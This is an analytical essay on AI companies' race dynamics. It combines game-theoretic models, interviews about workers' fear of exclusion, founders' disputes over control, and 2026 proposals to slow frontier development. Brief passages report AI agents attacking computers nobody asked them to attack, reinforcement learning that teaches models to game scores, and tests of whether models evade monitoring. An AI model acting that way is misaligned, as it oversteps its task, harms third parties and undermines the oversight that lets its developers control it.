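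The middle range, in which firms race only because they expect each other to, is (1 − g)β wide, where β is the rate at which a rival's progress reduces a firm's profits and g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the fastest possible development. The range disappears as β approaches zero, so it is the fear of losing out to a rival that creates these situations.

Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that develops a model internally for a long time before releasing it can build up a lead before anyone responds. In some cases, an agreement to show restraint may hold only if the delay before release is short, which is a reason to give outside evaluators access to unreleased models.

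This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous. The teams in their model choose their precautions once and can't respond to one another, so the leader can use information only to work out how many precautions it has to skip to stay ahead. Firms that can see a rival slow down and then slow down themselves can put information to much better use.

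### Will someone build it anyway?

Some models assume that advanced AI will be built. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that exactly one of two countries will develop AGI, and ask only whether each will speed up. They find that countries tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk, and that cooperation is more stable when the risk is greater. The model is useful for studying how fast countries will go, but it can't support the claim that somebody is bound to build AGI, because it assumes this from the start.

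Some people building AI talk the same way. Musk said in June 2025 that he had been reluctant to work on AI until he realized "it's happening whether I do it or not." This is close to true for an ordinary engineer, but whether it is true for the head of a leading company depends on why the other companies are racing.

The premise is true if at least one capable developer will continue whatever the rest do, but it is self-fulfilling if every capable developer would stop but expects the others to go on. In the version of the two-company game where the excluded company gets 40 and r is 50%, holding back is worth 79.2 if the rival also holds back and 30 if it races. Racing is worth 75 if the rival holds back and 40 if it also races. So a company should hold back only if it is more than about 70% sure that its rival will. Two companies that are each 60% sure will both race, and each will conclude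 that it was right to doubt the other.

At a risk of 60%, about 30% confidence is enough. So evidence that AI is dangerous can end this kind of race even if nobody becomes more trusting. Several company leaders said in 2026 that they would favor slowing down if their rivals did too, which suggests that the premise is at least partly self-fulfilling among them. But such statements are easy to make, and a company that meant to race would have a reason to make them.

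Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a treaty would be extremely unstable, because being months behind could mean being behind permanently. He could be right if a short secret sprint were enough to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model with hidden development, however, firms can keep holding back however long it takes to detect a rival's secret work, if the risk is high enough that getting ahead is not worth the danger. This requires the firms to recognize the danger.

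Even if someone will certainly build superintelligence, they may build it later or more carefully if you stay out. In the two-company game, one company's restraint halves the risk. "Someone will build it anyway" is a good reason to ignore your effect on the risk only if someone else would do the same work just as soon and with no more care.

Many founders have believed the opposite, that their rivals would be less careful. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, recounts how distrust of DeepMind helped produce OpenAI, and how distrust of OpenAI then led to Anthropic and xAI. Each new company gave the others another rival to worry about. In Tan's model, this motive can be strong enough to make a side deploy an AI that is otherwise worth nothing to it. If a side thinks its own AI has an 82% chance of being safe and its rival's has an 80% chance, it values being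 first at an extra 20, while deploying costs only 10.

### Whether racers misjudge their own interest

The players so far have known the odds, but *Making Sense of the Death Race* argues that real developers mostly don't act on such calculations and have misread their own interest. One reason is that they have grown used to extreme risks. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%, while engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance that a bridge will seriously fail in 50 years. Anesthesiologists made a similar mistake when, for more than two decades, they accepted a death rate about a hundred times higher than today's, partly because it compared well with the rest of medicine.

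The supplement also blames optimism about untested plans and a failure to *feel* what the predictions mean. Someone can say that AI will probably end the world without imagining the deaths of their own friends. Selection makes this worse, because people who were really convinced of the danger in 2015 did not start AI companies. The supplement adds that "if we don't do it, China will" can't have been the original motive, since OpenAI's founders weren't saying it when they started the company.

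Much of this is guesswork about what other people think, as noted in the supplement. Racing at Amodei's odds is also not necessarily a mistake. In the original two-company game, a selfish company should race at any risk up to 40%. But if companies believe that r is 20% when it is really 60%, they are racing when each would do better to hold back, whatever the other did. They would then need better information about the danger, but perhaps not a treaty.

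### Imposing the risk on others

A decision to race can be in a company's interest and still be wrong, because most of the people it endangers aren't players in the game. When one company races at an r of 10%, the risk of catastrophe rises from 1% to 5%. A bystander who would have 80 without a catastrophe loses 3.2 on average and gets nothing in return.

Häggström, a mathematical statistician, compares AI companies to a taxi driver who asks his passengers if he can jump an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. Unlike the driver, Sam Altman of OpenAI has asked hardly any of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

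A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. By the same arithmetic, the engineer who added 0.002 percentage points to the risk caused 160,000 expected deaths to improve her own prospects from 30 to 40. Häggström is reluctant to condemn a risk on this calculation alone, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses raises the problems of Pascal's wager. He relies more on his judgment that the current risk is far from tiny, and he thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

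The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that everyone has a "Faust parameter," the highest chance of extinction they would accept for the benefits of AI. His own is 2%, because AI might also save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

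He accepts that "someone else will do it" helps explain why companies race, but he does not accept that it excuses them. He says this reasoning, combined with the pursuit of short-term profit, is like always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. A company could reply that it lowers the total risk by replacing a more reckless rival. That would justify racing if it were true, but a company that profits from the conclusion is a poor judge of it, and its rivals may believe the same about themselves.

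Häggström argues for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In August 2025, he wrote that no such elections had taken place. He doesn't think companies need everyone's individual consent, since a single person could then veto any large engineering project.

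## Evidence from people who work at AI companies

In the two-company game, an engineer joined the race at almost any risk of catastrophe because she was better off with a stake than without one. The best evidence that real people think this way comes from Jasmine Sun, who wrote the New York Times essay about the permanent underclass. On June 4, 2026, Qureshi interviewed her for 80,000 Hours about what she had heard.

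### Sun's interviews

Sun spoke off the record with researchers at the leading AI companies, including friends, acquaintances and strangers, for about an hour each. She asked how optimistic they were about AI, and what advice they would give a normal American 17-year-old who gets Bs at school and doesn't think much about AI. Almost all of them, whatever their politics, said they had no idea what to advise, and they didn't expect many jobs to be left for such a person.

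She also asked why they were building the technology anyway. The more common answer was that the benefits would be worth the disruption, because AI could end disease, make goods very cheap and free people from drudgery. Many also believed that somebody would build superintelligence whatever they did. In Sun's summary, a worried researcher at Anthropic thinks that OpenAI, Google and xAI would carry on if Anthropic stopped. He reasons that he can at least make the product safer by staying, and that he might as well secure his own share of the future.

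People who reason this way treat the share almost as a bonus, so they might well have joined without it. For some younger workers, it seems to have been the main motive. Sun says she would not have written her essay without "lots and lots of conversations" with young people who were trying to get jobs at AI companies specifically because they feared being trapped in a permanent underclass. She told Truex that people in their twenties commonly give this as the reason they have to take a job.

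Sun, who regards much of the underclass talk as joking, concedes that the young workers may just have been afraid of having less money once AI pushes wages down. This only slightly weakens the exclusion version, which depends on people fearing poverty without a stake but not on their expecting that poverty to last forever. The joking weakens it more, because someone who jokes about escaping the underclass and then accepts a very well-paid job might have accepted it anyway.

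A close friend of Sun's, a doctoral student in AI at Berkeley, told her that about half of the friend's cohort had decided to graduate early to work at AI companies. Students had also chosen dissertation research that would help them get hired. This is one person's estimate for one cohort, and Sun doesn't say how many students would normally leave early. We also don't know the students' reasons. A student who could make $500,000 a year, as researchers at one of Meta's labs did, gives up $1.5 million by spending three more years on a doctorate. The pay alone could lead many students to leave early, even if they had never heard of the permanent underclass.

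### How far to trust what people told her

Sun's essay drew on more than 50 interviews over two and a half months, according to *notes on AI, labor, and China*. Her interviewees included economists, policymakers and researchers, but she gives no breakdown. She did not sample from a list of employees, so her own friends and people who are comfortable talking to a journalist are probably overrepresented. She has not published transcripts of the off-the-record conversations or a count of how many people gave each motive. Her reporting is good evidence that fear of exclusion motivates some recruits, but we can't tell from it whether they make up 5% of recruits or 50%.

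She had good reason to keep the conversations off the record, because AI companies restrict what their employees can say. *硅谷流传出一个恐怖概念* (格隆, 2026), a Chinese commentary on her essay, quotes her as saying that people who were very worried about jobs in private suddenly became optimists when she turned on the microphone. Public interviews therefore probably understate the fear.

Private conversations can mislead too. Sun says that "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley's start-up circles, where it is fashionable to seem ruthless, so people there may find it easier to admit to greed than to concern about safety. At the leading AI companies, however, technical staff respect safety research. Sun thinks an executive there might even feign concern about safety because the best researchers want to work for someone who cares about it.

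She also doubts that the fear is well founded. Most AI researchers have only worked in software, and she thinks this leads them to overestimate how easily AI can take over other jobs. Coding is unusually easy to automate because an AI has a huge number of examples to learn from, the whole task is inside a computer, and running a program shows whether it works. People may still join the industry because of the fear, even if it is mistaken.

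### What pay can explain

Sun argues that an ordinary liking for money can't fully explain how much talent is flowing into a few companies. But the pay is also extraordinary, and she mentions packages of $100 million for researchers whom rival companies want to poach. The Decoder's *AI made a tiny slice of Silicon Valley filthy rich* summarizes a social media post in which the venture capitalist Deedy Das estimated that about 10,000 founders and employees of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia had built fortunes of well over $20 million in the past five years. At OpenAI alone, 75 people reportedly became worth $30 million each in a single season.

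Das contrasts them with people who make less than $500,000 a year and feel they will never catch up. Someone making $500,000 a year would need 40 years to make $20 million, even with no taxes or spending. An engineer who wants to be rich therefore has good reason to move to an AI company, whatever she expects to happen to wages.

Das also reports talk of a permanent underclass, especially among younger workers. But the complaint he quotes is from someone who thinks that joining Anthropic two years earlier would have let them retire, which sounds more like envy than fear of poverty. Scott Alexander, in a passage quoted by City Journal, similarly thought the meme had spread among tech workers who worried that they were "just bourgeois well-off rather than future oligarch well-off." If he is right, many of these workers fear a loss of rank, which a modest stake wouldn't prevent.

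The former technology chiefs of Instagram, Box, Adept and Workday have even less reason to fear poverty. All of them gave up senior titles to join Anthropic as members of its technical staff. In *A Permanent AI-Driven Underclass?*, Kantrowitz (2026) rejects the theory that they were securing a share of the wealth before AI takes over everything. He thinks they saw a rare chance to work on a fast-improving technology at a company whose revenue was growing exponentially. He doesn't cite any of them on their motives, so this is his guess, but it is simpler than the theory he rejects.

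Pay also complicates the claim that fear speeds AI up. Companies pay the most to the few researchers who can make the most difference, who also have the least reason to worry about being poor. The recruits who fear being left out are mostly young and easier to replace. Their fear could therefore bring many people into AI but speed it up less than you would expect from their numbers.

The fear of being left without a share may do more harm outside AI companies than inside them. Sun knows many independent writers and policy advocates who have left their work for jobs at these companies. She thinks nobody can do credible journalism or policy advocacy about AI while working for one. If she is right, each move removes a critic, even if the company gains little.

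### Surveys and recorded interviews

No one appears to have published a survey of why a representative sample of AI company staff took their jobs. Surveys of AI researchers have mostly covered the dangers of AI. The research group AI Impacts ran one in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that 1,489 people responded, about a tenth of those contacted. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment was 10%, and the mean was 18%.

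*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a later survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. People with such views could still be rushing to get a stake. The engineer in the two-company game would join at a 90% risk of catastrophe and still prefer that everyone stopped, so estimates of danger are very weak evidence of why people take the job.

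Recorded interviews give more direct evidence of motives. The nonprofit Palisade Research filmed interviews with 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and had published 12 when Smartmania reported on them. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI needed real government oversight. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

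Palisade admits that its sample is not representative. It found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to take part, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. Safety team members are especially likely to say they joined to make AI safer. Participants also spoke on camera, and few people would say on camera that they joined for the shares.

### How to tell the motives apart

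Believing that superintelligence is inevitable removes one reason not to help build it, but someone who believes this could still become a teacher. Something else must make working at an AI company attractive, and each possible motive would leave different evidence.

| Motive | Evidence that would favor it over fear of exclusion |
|---|---|
| Ordinary wish for money | People would move just as readily to equally well-paid jobs outside AI. |
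| Interest in the work | They would do it for much lower pay, or go on doing it after becoming rich. |
| Hope for large benefits | They would do the same work at a public laboratory that gave them no shares. |
| Wanting safer hands on AI | They would choose employers by their safety record, and leave if they stopped believing that their work reduced the risk. |
| Preferring AI successors | They would resist keeping humans in control, even if their own wealth did not depend on it. |

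Someone who fears exclusion and an ambitious person who expects the shares to soar should both care about shares more than salary. But the frightened person wants shares as insurance, so she would accept them even when she could expect to make more money from something else. She should also hurry more when forecasts put superintelligence sooner, and relax once she has a large enough stake, however she got it.

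A survey could separate fear of exclusion from most other motives by asking employees whether they would still have taken the job if everyone were certain to get a decent share of the gains from AI. Someone who joined only to avoid being left with nothing would say no, while someone who loves the work or wants to be richer than the neighbors could still say yes.

Before Anthropic listed on the stock market in the fall of 2026, an ordinary person who wanted its shares had few options besides working there. Now anyone with savings can buy some. If fear of exclusion was a major reason for applying to Anthropic, applications from people with savings should have fallen relative to applications from people without any. But such a drop would be hard to interpret, because the listing also reduced the chance of getting rich quickly by joining early.

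If people joined AI companies mainly for security, many should leave once they have it. Das says that some of those who got rich have moved to New York to "live life," while others have started companies, often for status. But he doesn't say how many left, and those who stayed could still be afraid of losing their place to richer people.

The wish for AI successors would be the easiest motive to distinguish, since it makes a personal stake almost irrelevant. Sun met a few influential people who held views like this. One told her he worried less about what would happen to people after AGI than about "the monkeys," meaning humans, still running things. She doesn't think such views are common inside the companies. Hendrycks is more alarmed, and warns in *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) that utilitarians at AI companies who imagine a universe full of blissful AIs might risk human extinction to create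 it.

### People who gave up a stake

Jacob Coxon, one of the two engineers whose posts prompted the Defector column on the basilisk, left Anthropic in September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of data. In the resignation thread quoted in Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI models.

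He also gave up money when he resigned. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*, an Axios interview with him, that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares. Fear of exclusion should have made him wait. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he was not left without a stake, but his resignation shows that he was willing to turn down a larger one. That is harder to explain if he was afraid of falling behind than if he only wanted to avoid poverty.

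In a thread that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* (2026) gives in Turkish, Coxon says that many people at OpenAI have not really absorbed the risks. He thinks people at Anthropic understand them well but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they have to get there first. His account of his former colleagues does not mention fear of poverty. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its rivals, though he thought the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners. A researcher named Marks, quoted in Fortune (2026), also blames fear of "less responsible" competitors, along with commercial pressure. He adds that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

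These accounts are valuable because they come from people who worked alongside the people building AI. But both men are explaining why companies keep going, and a 25-year-old may have quite different reasons for applying to work at one. People may also be more willing to tell a colleague that they distrust OpenAI than that they are worried about money.

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. But Hubinger stayed. His job is to find ways of making AI do what people intend, so staying makes sense if he thinks he can reduce the danger. It would also make sense if he wanted to keep his shares, and his reply doesn't show which mattered more.

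A clearer example is an investor who wrote on an online forum that they had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first round, when the company was worth $1 billion, to avoid contributing to existential risk or seeming to endorse another AI company. By October 2026, the company was worth about $2 trillion, judging by the value of the shares it promised to its public benefit fund. Each $10,000 invested in that round would have grown to about $20 million, before allowing for shares issued since.

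Another participant asked for proof that the investor had been worried about the risk and hadn't simply expected a poor return. The earliest record the investor could offer was a comment from 2023. Others debated whether the refusal had achieved anything. One argued that a small investment would have made no difference, since plenty of other people were willing to put in money. Another replied that early investors matter much more than later ones, and that owning shares makes it harder to criticize the company or campaign for regulation. If so, the investor, who gave up a fortune by refusing, remained freer to do both.

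### Staff who doubt but stay

Far more people seem to have doubts than have left. Mills (2026), in a second *Scoop* for Axios on November 24, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI answered that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company.

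Employees who want to stop training may be acting in their own financial interest, even though their shares would probably lose value. In the two-company game, at a 50% risk, the engineer loses by leaving on her own, but if everyone stopped and the risk fell to 1%, her expected payoff would rise from 40 to about 79. A person who feared exclusion would therefore stay in the job and hope that somebody stops the race. Someone who stayed to make AI safer would hope for the same thing, so the doubts Mills reports are compatible with either motive.

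Mills's sources also discussed keeping the most powerful models inside the companies and letting outsiders benefit only through products. This might prevent some dangerous uses, but it would make the exclusion version more persuasive, because employees would have access to models that nobody else could buy.

Employees can also act together instead of leaving alone or staying quietly. Coxon urged researchers to use this moment to demand different conditions, and *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes leading researchers who are already organizing inside their companies. Such researchers are scarce, which is why a few of them earn $100 million and why they are hard to replace. If enough of them refused together to work on more powerful models, they could slow the race, which a frightened graduate looking for a first job could not do.

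## Evidence from founders, companies and investors

Founders and chief executives of AI companies can change the pace of AI far more than a frightened graduate can. Most are too rich to fear poverty, but they could still lose profits, market position, or a say in how people use the technology. Losing that say also fits the exclusion version, because a governing role is a kind of stake. Someone who builds AI to keep a rival from controlling it fears exclusion, even if they never think about money.

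Executives choose their public words with investors, regulators and recruits in mind, so private documents are more useful evidence. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued the company and Sam Altman in 2024 for abandoning its nonprofit aim. He lost in May 2026, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What Did Dario Amodei Say About Slowing Down AI Development?* The case revealed emails and notes that the founders wrote years before ChatGPT made the company famous.

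### Fear of Google, then of Musk

In May 2015, Altman told Musk in an email that he thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." Google had bought DeepMind, the AI laboratory led by Demis Hassabis, the year before. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation posted on LessWrong.

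Altman started from the first premise of the exclusion version, that somebody will build the technology whatever we do. But he drew a conclusion about who should build it, and he didn't mention money. OpenAI began that December as a nonprofit, which has no shares to give its founders, so founding it gave them no claim on future profits. However, Altman was writing to Musk, a billionaire who already worried about AI and soon became a backer, so he had a reason to choose an argument that Musk would like.

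Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it had a "one mind to rule the world" philosophy, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. The Verge Today (2026), covering the trial, called Hassabis "a constant figure of fear" for Musk and other OpenAI leaders.

In 2017, OpenAI's founders had this fear about each other. OpenAI says they realized early that year that they would need billions of dollars for computing. A nonprofit would have struggled to raise so much, so they discussed setting up a for-profit company and argued about who would run it. The Decoder reports OpenAI's claim that Musk wanted most of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive.

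Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of the other founders, objected in an email to Musk titled "Honest Thoughts." ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports that they warned him the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI." They wrote that Musk had said he didn't want such control, but the negotiation had convinced them that it was extremely important to him. They reminded him of his own fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship," and said it made no sense to guard against that with a structure that allowed another dictator. They also asked why Altman was so keen to be chief executive, and whether he had "political goals." Musk called the email "the final straw" and told them to either start something of their own or carry on as a nonprofit.

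Someone who thinks nobody should have that much control over AGI would want to divide it up, while someone who fears only that a rival will have it would try to get it first. Musk's terms fit the second description, although he asked only for initial control of the board and may have meant to share it later. Brockman and Sutskever argued for dividing control, which was also in their interest, because Musk's terms would have left them with less of it.

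Private documents can be biased too. By 2017 the founders were bargaining, and a person who wants a larger share may find it more dignified to warn of dictatorship than to ask for more. Each side in the lawsuit also publicized the documents that helped its case, and OpenAI had a strong reason to publish an email that made Musk look hungry for power. Neither problem affects Musk's complaint about DeepMind, which he made a year before the founders fell out over shares.

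### What Brockman wrote about money

Brockman did write about money in his private notes. In 2017, he described a possible break with Musk as "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and then asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics." Fortune (2026) called the notes the single most damaging piece of evidence against OpenAI, and the judge quoted them when she sent the case to trial.

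In May 2026, Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. Musk's lawyer asked him why he hadn't given most of it to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

Private notes can look worse when lawyers quote only part of them. Musk's court filing quoted an entry from November 2017 in which Brockman recorded a "conclusion" that the founders truly wanted a for-profit company. OpenAI responded by publishing more of the entry. It opens with remarks labeled with Altman's and Sutskever's first names, so at least part of it records what other people said. Brockman's question about $1 billion was about himself, so that defense doesn't apply to it.

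The notes are good evidence that one founder wanted to be very rich, but not that he was afraid of being left out. A billion dollars at 5% earns $50 million a year, which is more than anyone needs to stay out of a permanent underclass. His worry about "our ability to choose", which concerns control, is closer to a fear of exclusion. But he listed it alongside the money, and it is unclear from the notes which mattered more to him.

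### The risk of spending too little

The heads of larger companies have talked openly about the danger of falling behind. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, said on an earnings call in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting in AI was "dramatically greater" than that of overinvesting. Alphabet's capital spending, much of it on servers and data centers, rose from about $32 billion in 2023 to $53 billion in 2024 and $91 billion in 2025.

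Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made a similar argument on the *Access* podcast in September 2025. He said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that moving too slowly was the greater risk. A company that planned for superintelligence in five years would be poorly placed if it arrived in three, he said, and he expected it to be the most important technology in history. Meta's capital spending rose from $39 billion in 2024 to about $72 billion in 2025, and in January 2026 the company forecast at least $115 billion for that year.

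Their reasoning resembles Alice's when she decides whether a stake is worth buying. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion would lose half its value if it were left behind, and hurrying would waste $200 billion. Hurrying is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of being left behind by more than 20 percentage points. If the company could use the extra data centers for something else, as Pichai said Alphabet could, it would waste less, and a smaller reduction in that chance would justify hurrying.

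Both men were justifying enormous bills, and Pichai was speaking to the people who would pay them. The spending is better evidence than the words, because a company that didn't believe the argument would be wasting its own money. But a company that wasn't afraid of anything might spend just as much because customers are already paying for the computing power. If fear played a part, it was fear for the company's position. Neither executive had to worry about his own income, and neither said the spending was meant to stop someone else from ruling the world.

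### Separating wealth from control

Most shareholders get both money and votes, so it is hard to tell which they care about. Anthropic separated the two when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any before it.

The buyers got little control. The ordinary shares together carry 49.9% of the vote on general matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A single special share carries the other 50.1%, and the company's seven co-founders hold it through a joint company in which each has one vote. Anthropic warned in its filing that its structure could lead to decisions that hurt the value of the ordinary shares.

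Investors who paid $81.3 billion on those terms evidently wanted a claim on the profits and were willing to go without a say. The fear of being left without a share in AI's gains would explain this, but the ordinary hope of making money would explain it just as well.

The founders have made nearly the opposite choice. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that their special share carries no right to the company's profits. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that they also own about 240 million ordinary shares each and have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity. Because the votes are attached to the special share, the founders can give away their ordinary shares and keep control.

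People who mainly feared losing income would keep the shares and care much less about the votes. The pledge is therefore some of the best evidence that founders can value control for reasons other than money. But the founders may not keep the pledge, and they would still be extremely rich if they did, since a fifth of a fortune like Brockman's is $6 billion. Giving away money they could never spend also doesn't show whether they feared being poor before they had it.

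The founders' reasons for wanting control are harder to establish. Anthropic's filing describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission," but they would say this whether they believed it or just didn't want shareholders to overrule them. They don't have complete control, because a separate trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company.

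The arrangements for after the founders leave are more informative. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the directors will serve staggered three-year terms once most of the founders have gone and the special share has disappeared. Companies once used such terms to make hostile takeovers harder, because a buyer can't replace the whole board at once. Someone who feared that AI would fall into the wrong hands would have much more reason to care who took over the company after their departure than someone who wanted power only for themselves.

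### Falling behind China

Governments talk about exclusion more bluntly than companies do. President Trump answered Anthropic's call for a slowdown in September 2026 by saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter." Both remarks appear in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. Chinese officials and newspapers also criticized Anthropic's proposal. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes one response calling it a "Cold War playbook" and another calling it an attempt to preserve American dominance.

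Company leaders use the argument too. Zuckerberg has urged Washington to help American companies beat Chinese ones. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in his November essay that pausing AI development would be neither feasible nor desirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." This fear is purely about control, since he is worried about what such states would do with the technology, not about how much Americans would earn.

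But fear of China can't explain why American companies race each other. If China were the only worry, the leading American companies could agree to slow down while they stayed comfortably ahead. Amodei proposes something close to this, in which companies in democratic countries coordinate and limits on chip exports to China continue. Alberto thinks China is so far behind that the West could slow down without losing its lead.

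The New Indian Express column objects that Amodei wants the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time, which gives China little reason to cooperate. Verification would also be difficult. Satellites could count missiles during the Cold War, but a data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

Politicians who warn about China are probably giving their real reason for not slowing down, since they also act on it. Companies benefit from the warning because a government that thinks it is in a race is less likely to regulate them and more willing to help them with permits, electricity and contracts.

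### Calls to slow down

Several leaders of AI companies have asked to slow down, which is strange if they care above all about winning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Amodei gave two reasons to slow down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. Altman and Musk agreed within hours, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026).

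Amodei's plan had three steps. Outside evaluators would get the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits, and governments would then seek a deal with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed only to the first step, which would help outsiders verify a slowdown but would not by itself slow AI development. Amodei also wrote that a coordinated slowdown would not require companies to sacrifice "commercial advantage."

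Critics noted that Anthropic was asking for a slowdown that would help it by holding every company in place. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares on the strength of a $30 trillion potential market. A companion newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), adds that Amodei was very concerned, but not enough to delay the sale. Altman did rule out listing OpenAI in 2026, saying that with everything happening in safety it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Zee News, *It can take over the internet*).

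Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. In response, the New Indian Express column cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. By that logic, a leading company would ask for rules that cost its competitors more than they cost it.

Support for slowing down together is weak evidence of anyone's motives, because almost every motive leads to it. In the two-company game, a company that cared only about its own profits would still prefer both to hold back. Musk said only "Dario is right," which committed him to nothing. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that his company xAI had raised $20 billion to expand.

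A company reveals more when it slows down without waiting for the others. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, at "a real competitive cost." On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next flagship model from November to January and might extend the delay. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models to making them safe, and more than 100 other employees were joining them. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

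The announcement came 11 days after the share sale, so it can't have been a way to sell those shares. It may still have helped Anthropic's reputation, and how far the delay set the company back is hard to judge from outside. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for part of the lost time. A six-week delay also sets a company back much less if its main competitor has recently paused. At the very least, both companies were willing to lose some time without a guarantee that the other would match them, which a company ruled by the fear of falling behind would not have done.

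### Which limits suit whom?

A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and that nobody pass a limit without demonstrating adequate safeguards. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered human control, and that every leading company should be willing to say the same. In 2015, Altman had thought there was almost no chance of stopping AI.

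Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress mainly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower figure means better prediction. OpenAI published its own figures, which companies normally keep secret. On December 4, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and said he was eager to work on shared measures. But he thought a limit based on perplexity would have serious drawbacks.

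Kaplan's main objection is that a second stage, reinforcement learning, can make a model much more capable without changing the measure. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives some of his figures, with the measure labelled "loss." OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on an index of overall ability, while its o3 had a loss of 0.902 and scored 149. A limit on loss alone would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that companies could game the measure and that it would lead them to use more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to get high scores in ways its developers never intended. He would combine several checks, including tests of whether models can evade monitoring and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build the next one.

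Each company may prefer the measure on which it has more room to grow. Outsiders can't easily rule this out, because the answer depends on models the companies haven't released. But Kaplan's point about GPT-4.5 and o3 is sound whichever company it benefits. Both companies also gave competitors information they could have withheld, which makes more sense if each really wants to know whether the other is holding back. The disclosures don't establish whether it wants to know for humanity's sake or to protect its own market share.

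### Control or income?

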